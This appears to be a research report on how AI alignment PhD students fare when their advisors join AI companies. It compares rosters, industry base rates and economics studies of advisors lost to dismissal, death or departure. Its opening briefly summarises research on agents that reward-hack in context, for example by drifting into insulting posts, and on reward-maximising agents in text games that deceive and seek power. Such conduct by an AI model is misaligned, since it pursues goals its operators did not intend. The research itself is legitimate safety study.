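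The thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), examines why AI agents pursue goals that their operators did not intend. One part concerns feedback loops. For example, an agent asked to make a company's social media posts popular sees which posts did well and writes more like them, and it may end up writing insulting ones without any further training. Pan calls this in-context reward hacking. Another part uses text-based games to measure how well agents play and how ethically they behave. Agents built to maximise their reward tended to deceive and seek power, though simple changes improved their conduct.

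In the remaining part, Pan looked for such tendencies inside the model. As a language model works, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Pan trained a second model, a decoder, to answer ordinary questions about these activations, so that a person could ask what the first model was inclined to do. The method can also change how the first model behaves.

Pan had published the work on games in 2023 and the work on feedback loops in 2024, at a conference held before Transluce launched. Like Park at MIT, he had done much of the work for a thesis before his advisor had less time for him. Steinhardt did not co-write the paper on games, whose last author was Dan Hendrycks, so Pan already had senior collaborators outside the group.

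Transluce would have been a natural employer for him, since it also builds tools for understanding what happens inside AI models. If he had gone there, he would have followed his advisor, though not to a frontier company as defined here. None of Steinhardt's students named here is known to have joined Transluce.

Jones was already Steinhardt's student when he won a fellowship for doctoral research on AI safety in 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones*. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) lists him as a researcher at Anthropic in April 2025. When Transluce launched in October 2024, he may have been near the end of his doctorate or may already have left Berkeley. His place on the roster is provisional until a thesis or CV shows when he left.

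Steinhardt and Dan Klein advised Ruiqi Zhong. Klein also advised Jessy Lin in Dragan's group. In May 2025, Zhong described himself in *Ruiqi Zhong* as a PhD student at Berkeley and a part-time research scientist at Anthropic. He worked on scalable oversight, the main interest of Bowman's group at NYU. His start date at Anthropic is unknown, so he may have begun there before Steinhardt launched Transluce. It is unconfirmed whether he has since finished the degree or changed jobs.

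Jiahai Feng was at a much earlier stage. He finished his undergraduate degree at MIT in 2023 and was still a doctoral student at Berkeley in March 2025, advised by Steinhardt and Stuart Russell. He can't have been beyond his second year when Transluce launched. If he started in autumn 2023, he wouldn't reach the US median time to a doctorate until 2029. Russell, who also works on AI safety, could advise him if Steinhardt became too busy. Feng's 2025 web page lists a preprint with both professors on how language models generalise from newly learned facts.

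Alexander Wei and Jean-Stanislas Denain may also have been on the roster, but their dates and next jobs are unconfirmed. Meena Jagadeesan, who wrote the paper on feedback loops with Pan, Jones and Steinhardt, may have been on it too.

### Krueger's move to Montréal

Krueger was on the Cambridge faculty from 2021 to 2024. His students faced two absences within about a year, first when he helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) in 2023, and then when he left Cambridge. Center for AI Policy's *David Krueger* describes him as a Cambridge professor who had been a research director at the institute. How he supervised students during the government job is unknown.

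In 2024 Krueger became an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and joined Mila, the AI institute where he had trained. He had previously been an assistant professor at Cambridge, according to MATS's *David Krueger*. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* describes his aim as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI through research, outreach and advocacy. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to inform and organise the public around large-scale risks from AI. Any Cambridge student he continued to supervise remotely would have had to share his time with a new university and a new organisation.

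Lauro Langosco, Usman Anwar, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui were reportedly among David Krueger's doctoral students at Cambridge. ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* (2024), a page for a programme that matches new AI safety researchers with mentors, lists Langosco in 2023 as Krueger's PhD student and Anwar in 2024 as a Cambridge PhD student, without naming Anwar's supervisor. Anwar and Krasheninnikov wrote papers with Krueger, which is evidence that they were in his group but doesn't prove that he supervised them. The dates of Siddiqui's doctorate are unconfirmed.

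Krueger moved to another university, so a transfer was at least possible for his students, as it was for Xiao's students from Wisconsin. It is unconfirmed whether any of the four transferred, who became each student's formal supervisor, when they finished, or where they went next. Cambridge theses should settle some of this soon, because a British doctorate usually takes three to four years and a student who started under Krueger in autumn 2022 has already had four.

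Anwar was probably less affected by the move than a student paid from Krueger's grants would have been, because he held fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Such awards can, however, come with conditions about where the student studies.

The group's research also suited a supervisor in another country. Krasheninnikov and Krueger studied activation steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour while it runs. In its simplest form, a researcher adds a fixed vector *v* to the model's activations *h*:

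*h*′ = *h* + *v*.

They tested this on a small artificial classification problem. Fixed vectors did worse as the task became more complicated, for instance when the researchers tried to steer several attributes at once. More flexible methods worked better but needed more data. Unlike the influence study that Grosse's students worked on at Anthropic, this research required no access to a company's model, so a student could have continued it from Cambridge with a supervisor in Montréal.

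Krueger also worked with Anwar and Krasheninnikov on a comparison of two ways to find steering vectors. Other researchers had published both methods in autumn 2023, so the three began this work no earlier than about a year before his move.

### The two groups counted

| | Steinhardt, Berkeley | Krueger, Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Named students on roster, including provisional ones | 6 | 4 |
| Frontier company | 3 | 0 known |
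| Other company | 0 known | 0 known |
| Nonprofit or government | 0 known | 0 known |
| Academia | 0 known | 0 known |
| Still enrolled when last recorded | 1 | 0 known |
| Unknown | 2 | 4 |

The three at frontier companies are Jones, Zhong and Pan. Zhong worked at Anthropic and Pan at xAI while they were still students. Counting Pan depends on treating xAI as a frontier company, which seems fair because its general models compete with those of the other three companies. Otherwise he would move to "other company". Jiahai Feng is the one student still enrolled, and the outcomes for Wei and Denain are unknown.

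All four outcomes for Krueger's group are unknown, so the comparison rests on Steinhardt's students for now. Leaving out Jiahai Feng, who had probably not reached the job market, three to five of the other five joined a frontier company. Russell had stayed at Berkeley, and four of his six known graduates whom Dragan did not also advise joined one. The two groups are similar, so there is no sign that more of Steinhardt's students went to companies because of his second job. But the groups are tiny, and even if the five were a random sample, three out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

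If Steinhardt had joined Anthropic in October 2024 instead of launching Transluce, it could have looked as if Jones and Zhong got their jobs there because of him. If he had joined xAI, it could have looked as if Pan did. Either conclusion would have been wrong, because all three took their jobs without an advisor at the company.

Three of the five students went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, which gives a rough base rate of 60% ÷ 4 = 15% for joining any particular one of these companies. If Wei and Denain also joined one of the four, the rate rises to 25%. In a group of eight students deciding independently, three or more would join the advisor's new company by chance about 11% of the time at the lower rate and 32% at the higher one, so three apparent followers would not be very surprising in either case.

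However, these rates would probably be lower with a complete roster, because people who join well-known companies are easier to find. If Steinhardt had five more students in 2024 and all went elsewhere, three out of ten would give 7.5% per company. Three followers in a group of eight would then happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A full list of his students would therefore help settle the question more than further detail about the known ones.

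His students were also unusually sought after. Jones and Pan both won Future of Life Institute fellowships, so a funder had already selected them for their interest in AI safety. A much smaller share of graduates from the wider Berkeley lab went to frontier companies. BAIR's 2026 showcase lists one graduate going to xAI and one to each of the other three companies, or about 4% per company among those who gave their plans.

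Lisa Dunlap, the graduate going to Anthropic, is closer to Steinhardt's group than most of the others. She worked on auditing generative models, and her thesis was about diagnosing how models behave. Her advisors were Trevor Darrell and Joseph Gonzalez, so a student could reach Anthropic with this kind of work from another Berkeley group. What students in the field work on may matter more than where their advisor works.

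Krueger's students would have been hard to compare with Steinhardt's even with complete records. They entered the job market from Britain, after a shorter degree, and London has both Google DeepMind's headquarters and a large government institute for AI safety. If more of them went into government than Steinhardt's students did, location could be the reason. Krueger's own time at the institute could also be a reason, since he could recommend people there much as Dragan could at DeepMind.

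### Students who leave before their advisor

Collin Burns, another of Steinhardt's doctoral students, reportedly went to OpenAI before Steinhardt launched Transluce. He therefore doesn't belong on the list of students Steinhardt had when he left, and Steinhardt's new job can't have caused Burns's move. Lawrence Chan had likewise started at METR almost a year before Dragan joined Google DeepMind.

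If Steinhardt had later returned to OpenAI, Burns could have seemed to have followed him there, as Tsipras and Santurkar might seem to have followed Mądry. A company hiring people who work on one group's subject may also approach the professor and the students in the same year, and who accepts first could be a matter of chance.

Doctoral students in AI safety often work at an outside organisation before finishing, so such a job doesn't necessarily mean that a student's advisor is absent. The ERA Fellowship page lists Robert Kirk in 2024 as a fourth-year doctoral student at University College London and a research scientist at the government's AI Safety Institute. It lists Herbie Bradley in 2023 as a second-year student at Cambridge and a research scientist at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab. Neither entry mentions an advisor who had left. These examples make Pfau's job at the institute while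 he was Bowman's student at NYU look less unusual.

Students who joined frontier companies before their advisor left can still help measure the advisor's influence. If a group sent one student a year to these companies both before and after the advisor left, the rate did not change. Because AI companies were also growing, a rise would suggest influence only if it were larger than the rise over the same years in groups whose advisors stayed or went elsewhere. Steinhardt's group could provide part of that comparison if Jones, Zhong and Pan published the start dates of their company jobs. Any of them who started before October 2024 would count, like Burns, as having taken a company job before Steinhardt's time became scarce.

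## How many AI professors have left, and where AI doctorates go anyway

Bowman, Grosse, Duvenaud, Mądry and Dragan are among many professors who have taken jobs at AI companies. In July 2026 *The Atlantic* counted at least 80 current or former professors working at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. About 71% of new AI doctorates in the US and Canada also went to companies in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. A student of one of these professors was therefore likely to go into industry regardless of who supervised the thesis, but much less likely to join any particular company.

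### What the counts of professors include

*The Atlantic*'s rough count is more than 80, according to De Agostini (2026) in *Intelligenza artificiale*, who adds that observers think the true number is higher. The count covers many fields besides computer science. Anthropic's recent recruits included an economist from Stanford, a theoretical physicist from Maryland and a philosopher from Texas, while OpenAI had hired specialists in black holes and string theory. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* article, reports that since May Google and Anthropic have also hired three economics professors who study how AI affects jobs.

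We can't estimate how many alignment students were affected by multiplying 80 by the size of a typical research group. The count includes philosophers, whose students weren't training to do machine-learning research. It also includes former professors, some of whom may have resigned years ago and had no students left by 2022.

The Information published a list of professors' names the same month, and the Chinese journalist 张 repeats four of them in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta in July, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March. 张 places Barkeshli at the University of Virginia, but he is probably the Maryland physicist in *The Atlantic*'s article.

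Of the four, only Jain is described as on academic leave. A professor on leave may still decide not to return, as Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at Illinois who works on decision theory and AI, did. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced in March that he had been on leave at Anthropic and would give up his university post that fall to stay there. Any student counting on his return had about half a year to make other plans.

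### Six more departures

Six other professors come up often in discussions of these moves. The terms of their absence are mostly unconfirmed.

| Professor | Main field | Company | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, Texas | Quantum computing | OpenAI, from 2022 | Leave |
| Boaz Barak, Harvard | Theoretical computer science | OpenAI, from 2024 | Kept his Harvard post |
| Jelani Nelson, Berkeley | Algorithms | Anthropic, by July 2026 | Temporary absence |
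| Jacob Tsimerman, Toronto | Number theory | OpenAI, announced by July 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Sanmi Koyejo, Stanford | Trustworthy machine learning | Meta, from July 2026 | Unclear |
| Bo Li, Illinois | Trustworthy machine learning | Meta, from July 2026 | Unconfirmed |

Aaronson and Barak both worked on safety at OpenAI, and Tsimerman said he was joining its safety division, according to Jewish World Review. Taking a safety role makes a professor an alignment advisor under the definition used here, but these three are borderline cases because their students had mostly come to study theory or mathematics. A student of Tsimerman's who now needs a new advisor, for example, needs another number theorist. It is unconfirmed who was in each group when the professor left, or where those students went.

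Nelson doesn't fit the definition at all. He chaired Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science and is now at Anthropic. Wu (2026), in *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab*, a personal research report, reports that he is only temporarily away and is on the team that does the first and largest stage of training Anthropic's models. His absence may matter a great deal to a student of algorithms, but it doesn't reduce the number of people supervising alignment research.

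Koyejo and Li are the most relevant here because their groups worked on trustworthy machine learning, which tries to make models reliable, fair and secure, and because their students are still partway through their degrees. Meta also trains general AI models, so there is a good case for treating it, like xAI, as a frontier company. 张 writes that it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching or go on full leave. There is no known announcement of who will supervise either group's students.

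At least one of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford had already done the kind of work that companies hire for, developing Marin 32B, a well-regarded model that anyone can download and modify. If that student later joins Meta, this work would be as plausible an explanation as the connection to Koyejo.

Anyone could also count followers properly in these two groups by saving the lab pages now, listing every student and postdoc, and checking again in a few years. The list would exist before anyone knew who had joined Meta, whereas the list for Mądry's group has to be pieced together three years later from theses and web pages.

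### Where new AI doctorates go

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, is the usual source of figures on what AI graduates do next. In 2011, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went into industry and 41.6% into academia. By 2022, the shares were 70.7% and 20.0%, according to HPCwire's *Exciting Updates From Stanford HAI’s Seventh Annual AI Index Report* (2024). The article describes the second group as going on to "higher education", which here means university jobs rather than further study.

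Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) draws on the Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association's survey of university departments about their graduates. The association approached 297 departments, and 182 (61%) responded. The AI figures cover the US and Canada, so they are relevant to students at NYU, Toronto, MIT and Berkeley but not to Krueger's at Cambridge. The true shares will differ from those reported if the departments that didn't respond send more or fewer graduates to companies than the others.

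When the report came out, 2022 was the latest year with data, according to IEEE Spectrum's *15 Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2024*. 爱范儿 was still using the same shares in July 2026. The shares therefore describe the job market before nearly all the departures covered here. This makes them useful as a base rate, because the advisors' moves could not have influenced them much, but the rate for 2025 or 2026 graduates may be higher.

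The number of new AI PhDs entering academia changed little, even though their share fell. *The 2024 AI Index Report* (2024), a blog post summarising the findings, gives about 150 new AI PhDs in 2010 and about 360 in 2022. Roughly 40% of the 2010 group, or 60 people, took academic jobs, compared with 20% of the 2022 group, or 72 people. The number going into industry rose from about 60 to about 255, which accounts for almost all the growth. These numbers are less reliable than the shares because they also depend on how many departments answered the survey each year.

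At a base rate of 70.7%, about 5.7 students in a group of eight would go into industry without any influence from their advisor. If the students decided independently, all eight would do so in about 6% of groups (0.707⁸). So even if every student of a departed advisor went to some company, that would be only weak evidence that the advisor had influenced them.

The chance of joining one particular company is much harder to estimate from this figure. If each of the 360 new PhDs in 2022 had a 10% chance of joining Anthropic, about 36 would have gone there, or one in seven of everyone who went into industry. Anthropic was only about a year old then and can hardly have hired that many. A 10% rate for Bowman's students would have to come from their specialising in what Anthropic does or from later growth in its hiring, neither of which the AI Index measures.

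### Tracking 42,000 researchers

*Attention and Money Is All You Need*, by Ufuk Akcigit and three other economists, follows people for longer. The economists linked a large database of academic papers to US employment records, which give each person's employer and pay for every quarter from 2001 to 2021. They matched 63% of the author entries on papers to a person in the records. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI or a closely related subject than in any other field. By 2019, 68% of the AI researchers they tracked worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001.

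The definition of "industry" is unusually broad here. It covers everyone whose best-paid job is outside a university, college or similar school, so Lawrence Chan's job at the nonprofit METR would count. An American professor with an arrangement like Grosse's would also count as having left academia if the company paid more than the university, even while still supervising all their students.

About 2.2% of academic AI researchers left for industry each year around 2010, rising to 3.4% by 2021. For those under 40, the rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. 爱范儿 reports that researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older ones, and the paper's own rates make this believable. If the older group's rate in 2021 was a sixth of 6.6%, or 1.1%, and *s* is the share of academic researchers under 40, then

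6.6*s* + 1.1(1 − *s*) = 3.4,

which gives *s* = 42%. The median age of AI researchers in academia was about 42, so a little under half of them should indeed have been younger than 40.

The higher rate for the under-40s must include many people who simply finished their training and got a job, so it doesn't mean that young professors quit six times as often as older ones. A person enters the data with their first paper, and doctoral students paid as teaching or research assistants can appear as university employees. When such a student graduates and joins Google, the move looks in the data like a young researcher leaving academia.

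The same problem affects the finding that about 70% of those who left were still in industry within five years. If many of them were new graduates, the figure is little guide to how likely tenured professors with a post to return to are to come back. Five years is also close to the length of a doctorate in computer science, so most of a professor's original students would be gone by then.

The pay gap explains why so many leave. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 a year in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while the threshold in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The industry figures exclude gains on shares and unexercised stock options, so the real gap was probably wider. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, though perhaps partly because the data included more doctoral students and part-time teachers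 over time.

To see how leaving changes a researcher's output, the economists compared people who moved from a university to industry with people of the same age, in the same field and year, who moved to another academic job. Both groups had chosen to move, which makes the comparison fairer than one with researchers who stayed put. Three years after the move, those who went into industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers than they otherwise would have (the estimated effect was −1.04 on a logarithmic scale, and e^(−1.04) ≈ 0.35). They earned 63% more than those who stayed in academia.

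Mądry and Dragan both kept publishing with their students after leaving, so those students didn't lose an important co-author. The average also covers people who left between 2004 and 2018, when the frontier companies and their safety teams were much smaller or didn't yet exist.

More importantly, the study's main analysis shows that leaving for industry was already common among young AI researchers by 2021, but it doesn't link students to their advisors, so it can't show whether a student became more likely to leave after an advisor did. To test this, researchers could adapt the economists' comparison of movers with other movers. They could compare students whose professors joined companies with students whose professors changed universities in the same year, since both groups lose their advisor on campus.

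In the same records, the share of professors and other academics in AI who held two jobs rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. These figures miss most consulting work. Professors told Fortune that such arrangements had become rarer, and both may be true, because the employment data end before ChatGPT appeared and competition for researchers increased.

### Why strong students are more likely to go

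The base rate also depends on how well a student has published. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The two groups had submitted similar work, so the effect probably comes from publication itself.

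Some of the students in the earlier sections, including Park and Pan, had published such papers before their advisors had less time for them, so they would have had a better than average chance of being hired by a company even if their advisors had taken no other job. The effect differed by gender. Men were more likely than women to end up at top firms, while female students and postdocs became more likely to get tenure-track jobs after a publication.

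The paper also reports that, among PhD graduates who had published in computer science, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from around 61% in 2005 to 47% in 2020. The 2020 share is more than twice the 20% that the AI Index reports for 2022, but the AI Index figure covers only AI and measures jobs at a different point after the degree. Using the computer science figure for alignment students would make their moves to companies look more surprising than they were.

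### Graduates of labs whose heads stayed

Alignment students are most comparable to graduates of similar groups whose heads did not join a frontier company. Three lists in the earlier sections give graduates' next jobs.

| Graduates | With a known next job | At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| He He's students at NYU, 2024 | 3 | 2 |
| Stuart Russell's students at Berkeley, without those Dragan also advised | 6 | 4 |
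| Berkeley's AI lab, 2026 showcase | 23 | 4 |

Six of He He's and Russell's nine students (67%) went to frontier companies, compared with 17% for the wider Berkeley lab. He He's third graduate went to Meta, so all three of hers would count if Meta were classed as a frontier company.

Random variation alone makes both rates very uncertain. If the nine were a random sample, six out of nine would fit a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. For the Berkeley lab, the range is about 5% to 39%. The showcase also lists 14 graduates who gave no next step. The rate for all 37 graduates would be 11% if none of the 14 joined one of the four companies, and 49% if all of them did. Niklas Lauffer, one of Russell's students, also appears in the showcase, so the lists are not fully independent.

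Neither He He nor Russell is known to have left for a frontier company, but both worked closely with someone who did. He He led the NYU group with Bowman, and one of her students went to Anthropic. Russell and Dragan belonged to the same Berkeley center, and two of his students went to Google DeepMind. If Bowman or Dragan helped any of these students get their jobs, the comparison groups include some of the influence they are meant to exclude. A base rate taken from these groups would then be too high, and comparing against it would understate the departed advisors' influence on their own students.

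Choosing a lab further away avoids this problem, but its graduates have less reason to join a safety team. The Berkeley showcase, for example, covers every kind of AI research, including robotics and computer vision. Even so, the Berkeley lab's professors include Dragan, and Andrew Gordon Wilson's separate group at NYU also has an alumnus at Anthropic. By 2026, it was hard to find a strong machine-learning group where nobody had a former colleague at one of these companies.

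Whether a group's record looks remarkable can depend on which graduates it is compared with. If graduates who join the four companies are spread evenly among them, a graduate's chance of joining any one company is about 4% based on the Berkeley showcase and about 17% based on He He's and Russell's students. In a group of eight students deciding independently, three or more would join the advisor's company by chance about once in 250 groups at the 4% rate and about once in seven at the 17% rate.

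## What research in other fields finds about students who lose an advisor

Base rates can help show whether a departed advisor drew students to a company, but not whether losing the advisor harmed the students' research or careers. Comparing students whose advisors left with students whose advisors stayed can mislead, because companies recruit prominent professors, who tend to attract strong students. Economists have therefore studied professors who were removed for reasons unconnected with their students, such as political dismissal or sudden death. These cases are an imperfect comparison, because a professor who moves to Anthropic can still read students' drafts and offer them jobs, unlike one who has died or gone into exile.

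### Mathematicians dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, and most German professors were civil servants. Universities dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, used the dismissals to estimate how much a department's quality affects its PhD students. His data cover 690 people who received mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938.

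The best students usually choose the best departments, so their later success doesn't show how much the professors contributed. The dismissals changed the quality of departments for reasons unrelated to the students, and they affected some departments much more than others. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Waldinger could therefore compare changes in students' outcomes at the affected departments with changes elsewhere over the same years. Most vacancies stayed open for years, partly because the states didn't want to pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary.

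In simplified form, his model is

outcome = *b* × (average faculty quality) + *c* × (students per professor) + department effect + year effect + other factors.

He measured quality by citations to professors' papers from 1925 to 1932. The department effect accounts for lasting advantages such as Göttingen's reputation, and the year effect for anything that affected all departments alike, such as national limits on enrolment. To estimate *b* and *c*, he used only the changes in quality and student numbers per professor that the dismissals caused. This method works only if the affected and unaffected departments had followed similar trends before 1933, which he checked in several ways. The results also held when he left out Jewish students, who faced persecution themselves.

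| Outcome | All students | Effect of one standard deviation better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Work cited at least once | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, but they measure changes in a department's average quality, not the loss of a student's own advisor. If a department's three professors score 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2. It falls to 1.5 if the strongest leaves and rises to 2.5 if the weakest leaves, but in both cases students lose their advisor. Some German departments improved by this measure. Times Higher Education reported that the students who suffered most had been supervised by highly cited professors, but the main estimates don't match students with their supervisors.

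This limits what we can learn from the results about one professor leaving a large department. In a group of 18 professors, the size of NYU's machine learning lab, losing someone with twice the average citations would lower the group's average by only about 6%. The professor's own students might lose a great deal even though the typical student would hardly notice.

The dismissals were also much more disruptive than a leave of absence. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated immediately, and the few who stayed could no longer use university resources, so even unofficial supervision was extremely difficult. Mądry and Dragan, by contrast, kept publishing with their students. Waldinger's data include only people who finished, so they can't be used to measure how many students gave up.

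### Physics students who got a new advisor

Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, studied what happened to students in a leading Japanese physics programme when their advisor retired, moved or died. Some of the advisors were therefore still alive and reachable, as the alignment advisors are. In Japan, students who lose an advisor usually stay in the programme and continue their projects under a new one.

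Kikuchi and Nakajima measured how much each student's publication record improved between the master's degree and the doctorate. Measuring improvement removes lasting differences in ability, since a student who is always productive will be productive at both stages. They then compared successive groups of students in the same laboratory. If advisor A supervised one group and advisor B the next, then, roughly,

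difference in average improvement = (*q*(B) − *q*(A)) + chance,

where *q* is how much an advisor adds to a student's progress. In a laboratory that keeps the same advisor, only chance remains. The new advisor may be better or worse than the old one, so the differences can cancel out across many laboratories while still making the results more spread out. The extra spread shows how much advisors differ.

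Advisors differed a lot in their effect on students. A doctoral student whose advisor was one standard deviation better improved by 0.54 standard deviations more and published 0.64 more first-author papers in top journals. Changing advisors had no significant effect on average, because the effect depended on who took over.

Students can often see a retirement coming and may choose another laboratory, so Kikuchi and Nakajima repeated the analysis with only the advisors who had moved or died. They still found large differences between advisors. A departed advisor might also have kept guiding students while a colleague signed the forms, but they showed that their figure would still be a valid minimum for how much advisors differ.

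Of the studies with a clear research design, this Japanese study comes closest to the situation of a student whose professor has gone to a company. The main difference is that the Japanese students got a new advisor. Park and Khaddaj at MIT finished with Mądry as their only listed advisor, so there may have been no one to take over the advising he no longer had time for. The study found no average effect, which is somewhat reassuring for a student like Pfau, whom He He already co-advised, but less so for a student whose advisor keeps the title and is rarely available.

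Neither this study nor Waldinger's estimates how a departure affects whether students finish or how long they take. Waldinger cites a 2003 study by van Ours and Ridder, who found that Dutch economics students with more research-active supervisors were less likely to drop out and more likely to finish, but those supervisors may have attracted better students.

### Collaborators of scientists who died suddenly

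Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the coauthors of 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They identified 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of US medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar people whose eminent coauthor had not died. The comparison separates the effect of the death from the normal rise and fall of a research career.

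The coauthors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by about 8%. It fell by about 5% even when the economists left out papers written with the star, so the loss of joint papers explains only part of the decline. The decline took three to four years to become clear, and the coauthors did not recover. The economists suggest that coauthors take time to use up the star's last ideas and may not feel the absence until their next grant application.

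Azoulay and colleagues then tried to find out what the coauthors had lost. If it was help with funding, those whose star had close ties to the committees that award federal grants should have suffered more, but they didn't. Coauthors at the same institution as the star didn't clearly suffer more than those elsewhere either. Those whose research topics overlapped most with the star's did suffer more. Their loss is given as 12.2%, which, judging from the paper's coefficients, comes on top of the roughly 6.5% that other coauthors lost. The researchers concluded that the star had been a source of ideas that others couldn't easily replace.

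Si and Wang (2026) also studied the unexpected deaths of eminent life scientists. They measured the intellectual distance between two collaborators based on what each had published and cited. High-quality output fell significantly only for people intellectually close to the scientist who died. Doctoral students often get their topic from their advisor, so most would probably count as close.

However, these are studies of established researchers. About 8% of the coauthors in the 2010 study had trained under the star, and the economists left out anyone less than five years past their degree, so nobody in the sample was still a student when the star died. MIT News reported from an early version of the paper that a former trainee might lose twice as much as another collaborator. In the revised version, former trainees did not differ significantly from other coauthors, but the estimate is so imprecise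 that they could have lost about 8% more or nothing at all. The effect was larger for people earlier in their careers and undetectable after about 25 years, which suggests that students might be more vulnerable.

A professor who joins a company can still supply ideas, so the student should lose less than after an advisor's death. The difference depends on what the company lets the professor discuss. A student may get more ideas from monthly meetings with an advisor who can talk about current work than from weekly meetings with one who can't.

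### Outsiders who enter the field

A scientist's death can also make room for other people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. Each field consisted of the papers the scientist had led in the last five years of life, plus papers with similar content found by an algorithm. The algorithm ignored citations and collaborations, so a field could include people who had never met the scientist.

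After the star's death, former collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published more. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues put that increase at 8.6% on average. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Most came from other fields and were not the star's existing rivals.

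This is the best outside evidence that a professor's departure can create opportunities for others, but fewer outsiders entered when the star's collaborators could limit access to grants or journals. There was also suggestive evidence of less entry where the field relied on a narrow set of methods or its researchers were closely connected.

The result may not fully apply to a professor who is still alive. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and most of the new entry was in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that stars had used their control of funding or journals to keep people out. Bowman, Mądry and Dragan kept their reputations when they left and gained access to models and computing power that few universities can match, so outsiders might find them more intimidating than before.

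Their departures do free up a place in the university. If a department hires someone else, or gives the professor's admissions places to a colleague, a newcomer could benefit without challenging anyone. This process differs from the one in the study, which measured papers and grants, not student places. The economists also warned against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences. Alignment research is younger than most of the fields they studied, and its leading figures have had less time to discourage rivals.

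### AI professors who left for industry

Of these economists, only Gofman and Jin (2024) studied AI professors, in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. In the 2022 version of the paper, they identified 211 who left North American universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Among them, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded companies. Gofman and Jin also examined 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI start-ups.

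For each university and graduation year, the study measured losses of tenured AI professors four to six years before graduation and, separately, one to three years before. A one-standard-deviation increase in the earlier losses was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders. Those who did found companies raised about 20%, or $1.66 million, less early funding than average. Losses one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did departures of untenured professors. Founders with graduate degrees were more affected than those with only a bachelor's.

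Gofman and Jin conclude that later students missed out on specialised knowledge, since students who had met a professor could learn something before the professor left. The timing supports this better for master's students than for doctoral students. A student who finished a two-year master's degree in 2018 would have enrolled after all the 2012–2014 departures. But a PhD student who graduated in 2018 after the median 5.7 years would have started around 2012, so some of those departures would have come during the student's first two years. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, which described the first draft of the paper, reported that the effect was largest for PhD students and most pronounced for those who enrolled after the professor had left.

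Unlike the dismissals and deaths, these departures were voluntary, so something else might have caused both the departures and the lack of start-ups. Gofman and Jin tested several possibilities. A weak local economy is an unlikely explanation, because 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university, and these founders were more affected than those who stayed. A general decline at the university should have reduced other software start-ups too, but they found no sign of this. Affected universities also did not enrol fewer PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships.

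These checks don't rule out a decline limited to AI. A university that cut its support for AI research might lose professors and produce fewer AI start-ups, with no effect on other software companies, and applicants might not notice for years.

Professors may also have taken their best students with them, as Hinton did with two graduate students when he moved to Google in 2013, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. Those students would be missing from the count of founders because they had followed their advisor. Gofman and Jin consider this unlikely because professors would mostly recruit students they had taught. Those students would graduate within a few years of the departure, and Gofman and Jin found no effect in that period.

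But their data could easily have missed it. With 504 founders from 84 universities over nine years, the average university produced about two founders every three years. If a professor hired three students, and perhaps one in twenty would otherwise have started a company, the university would lose an expected 0.15 of a founder. An advisor's own students could therefore often follow the advisor without it showing up in these figures.

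The setting resembles that of the alignment groups because the professors were alive, worked in AI and could hire, and some kept a university post. But founding a start-up is a poor measure of success for students who want to do safety research, so the direction and timing of the effect are more useful here than its size.

### What the findings predict for the alignment groups

Students who were already working on a thesis when their advisor left should, on average, publish about as much as similar students, as long as someone capable takes over. Their results should vary more, with some students gaining and others doing badly. This prediction is based on what happened to the Japanese physicists, so it is least reliable for students who got no new advisor.

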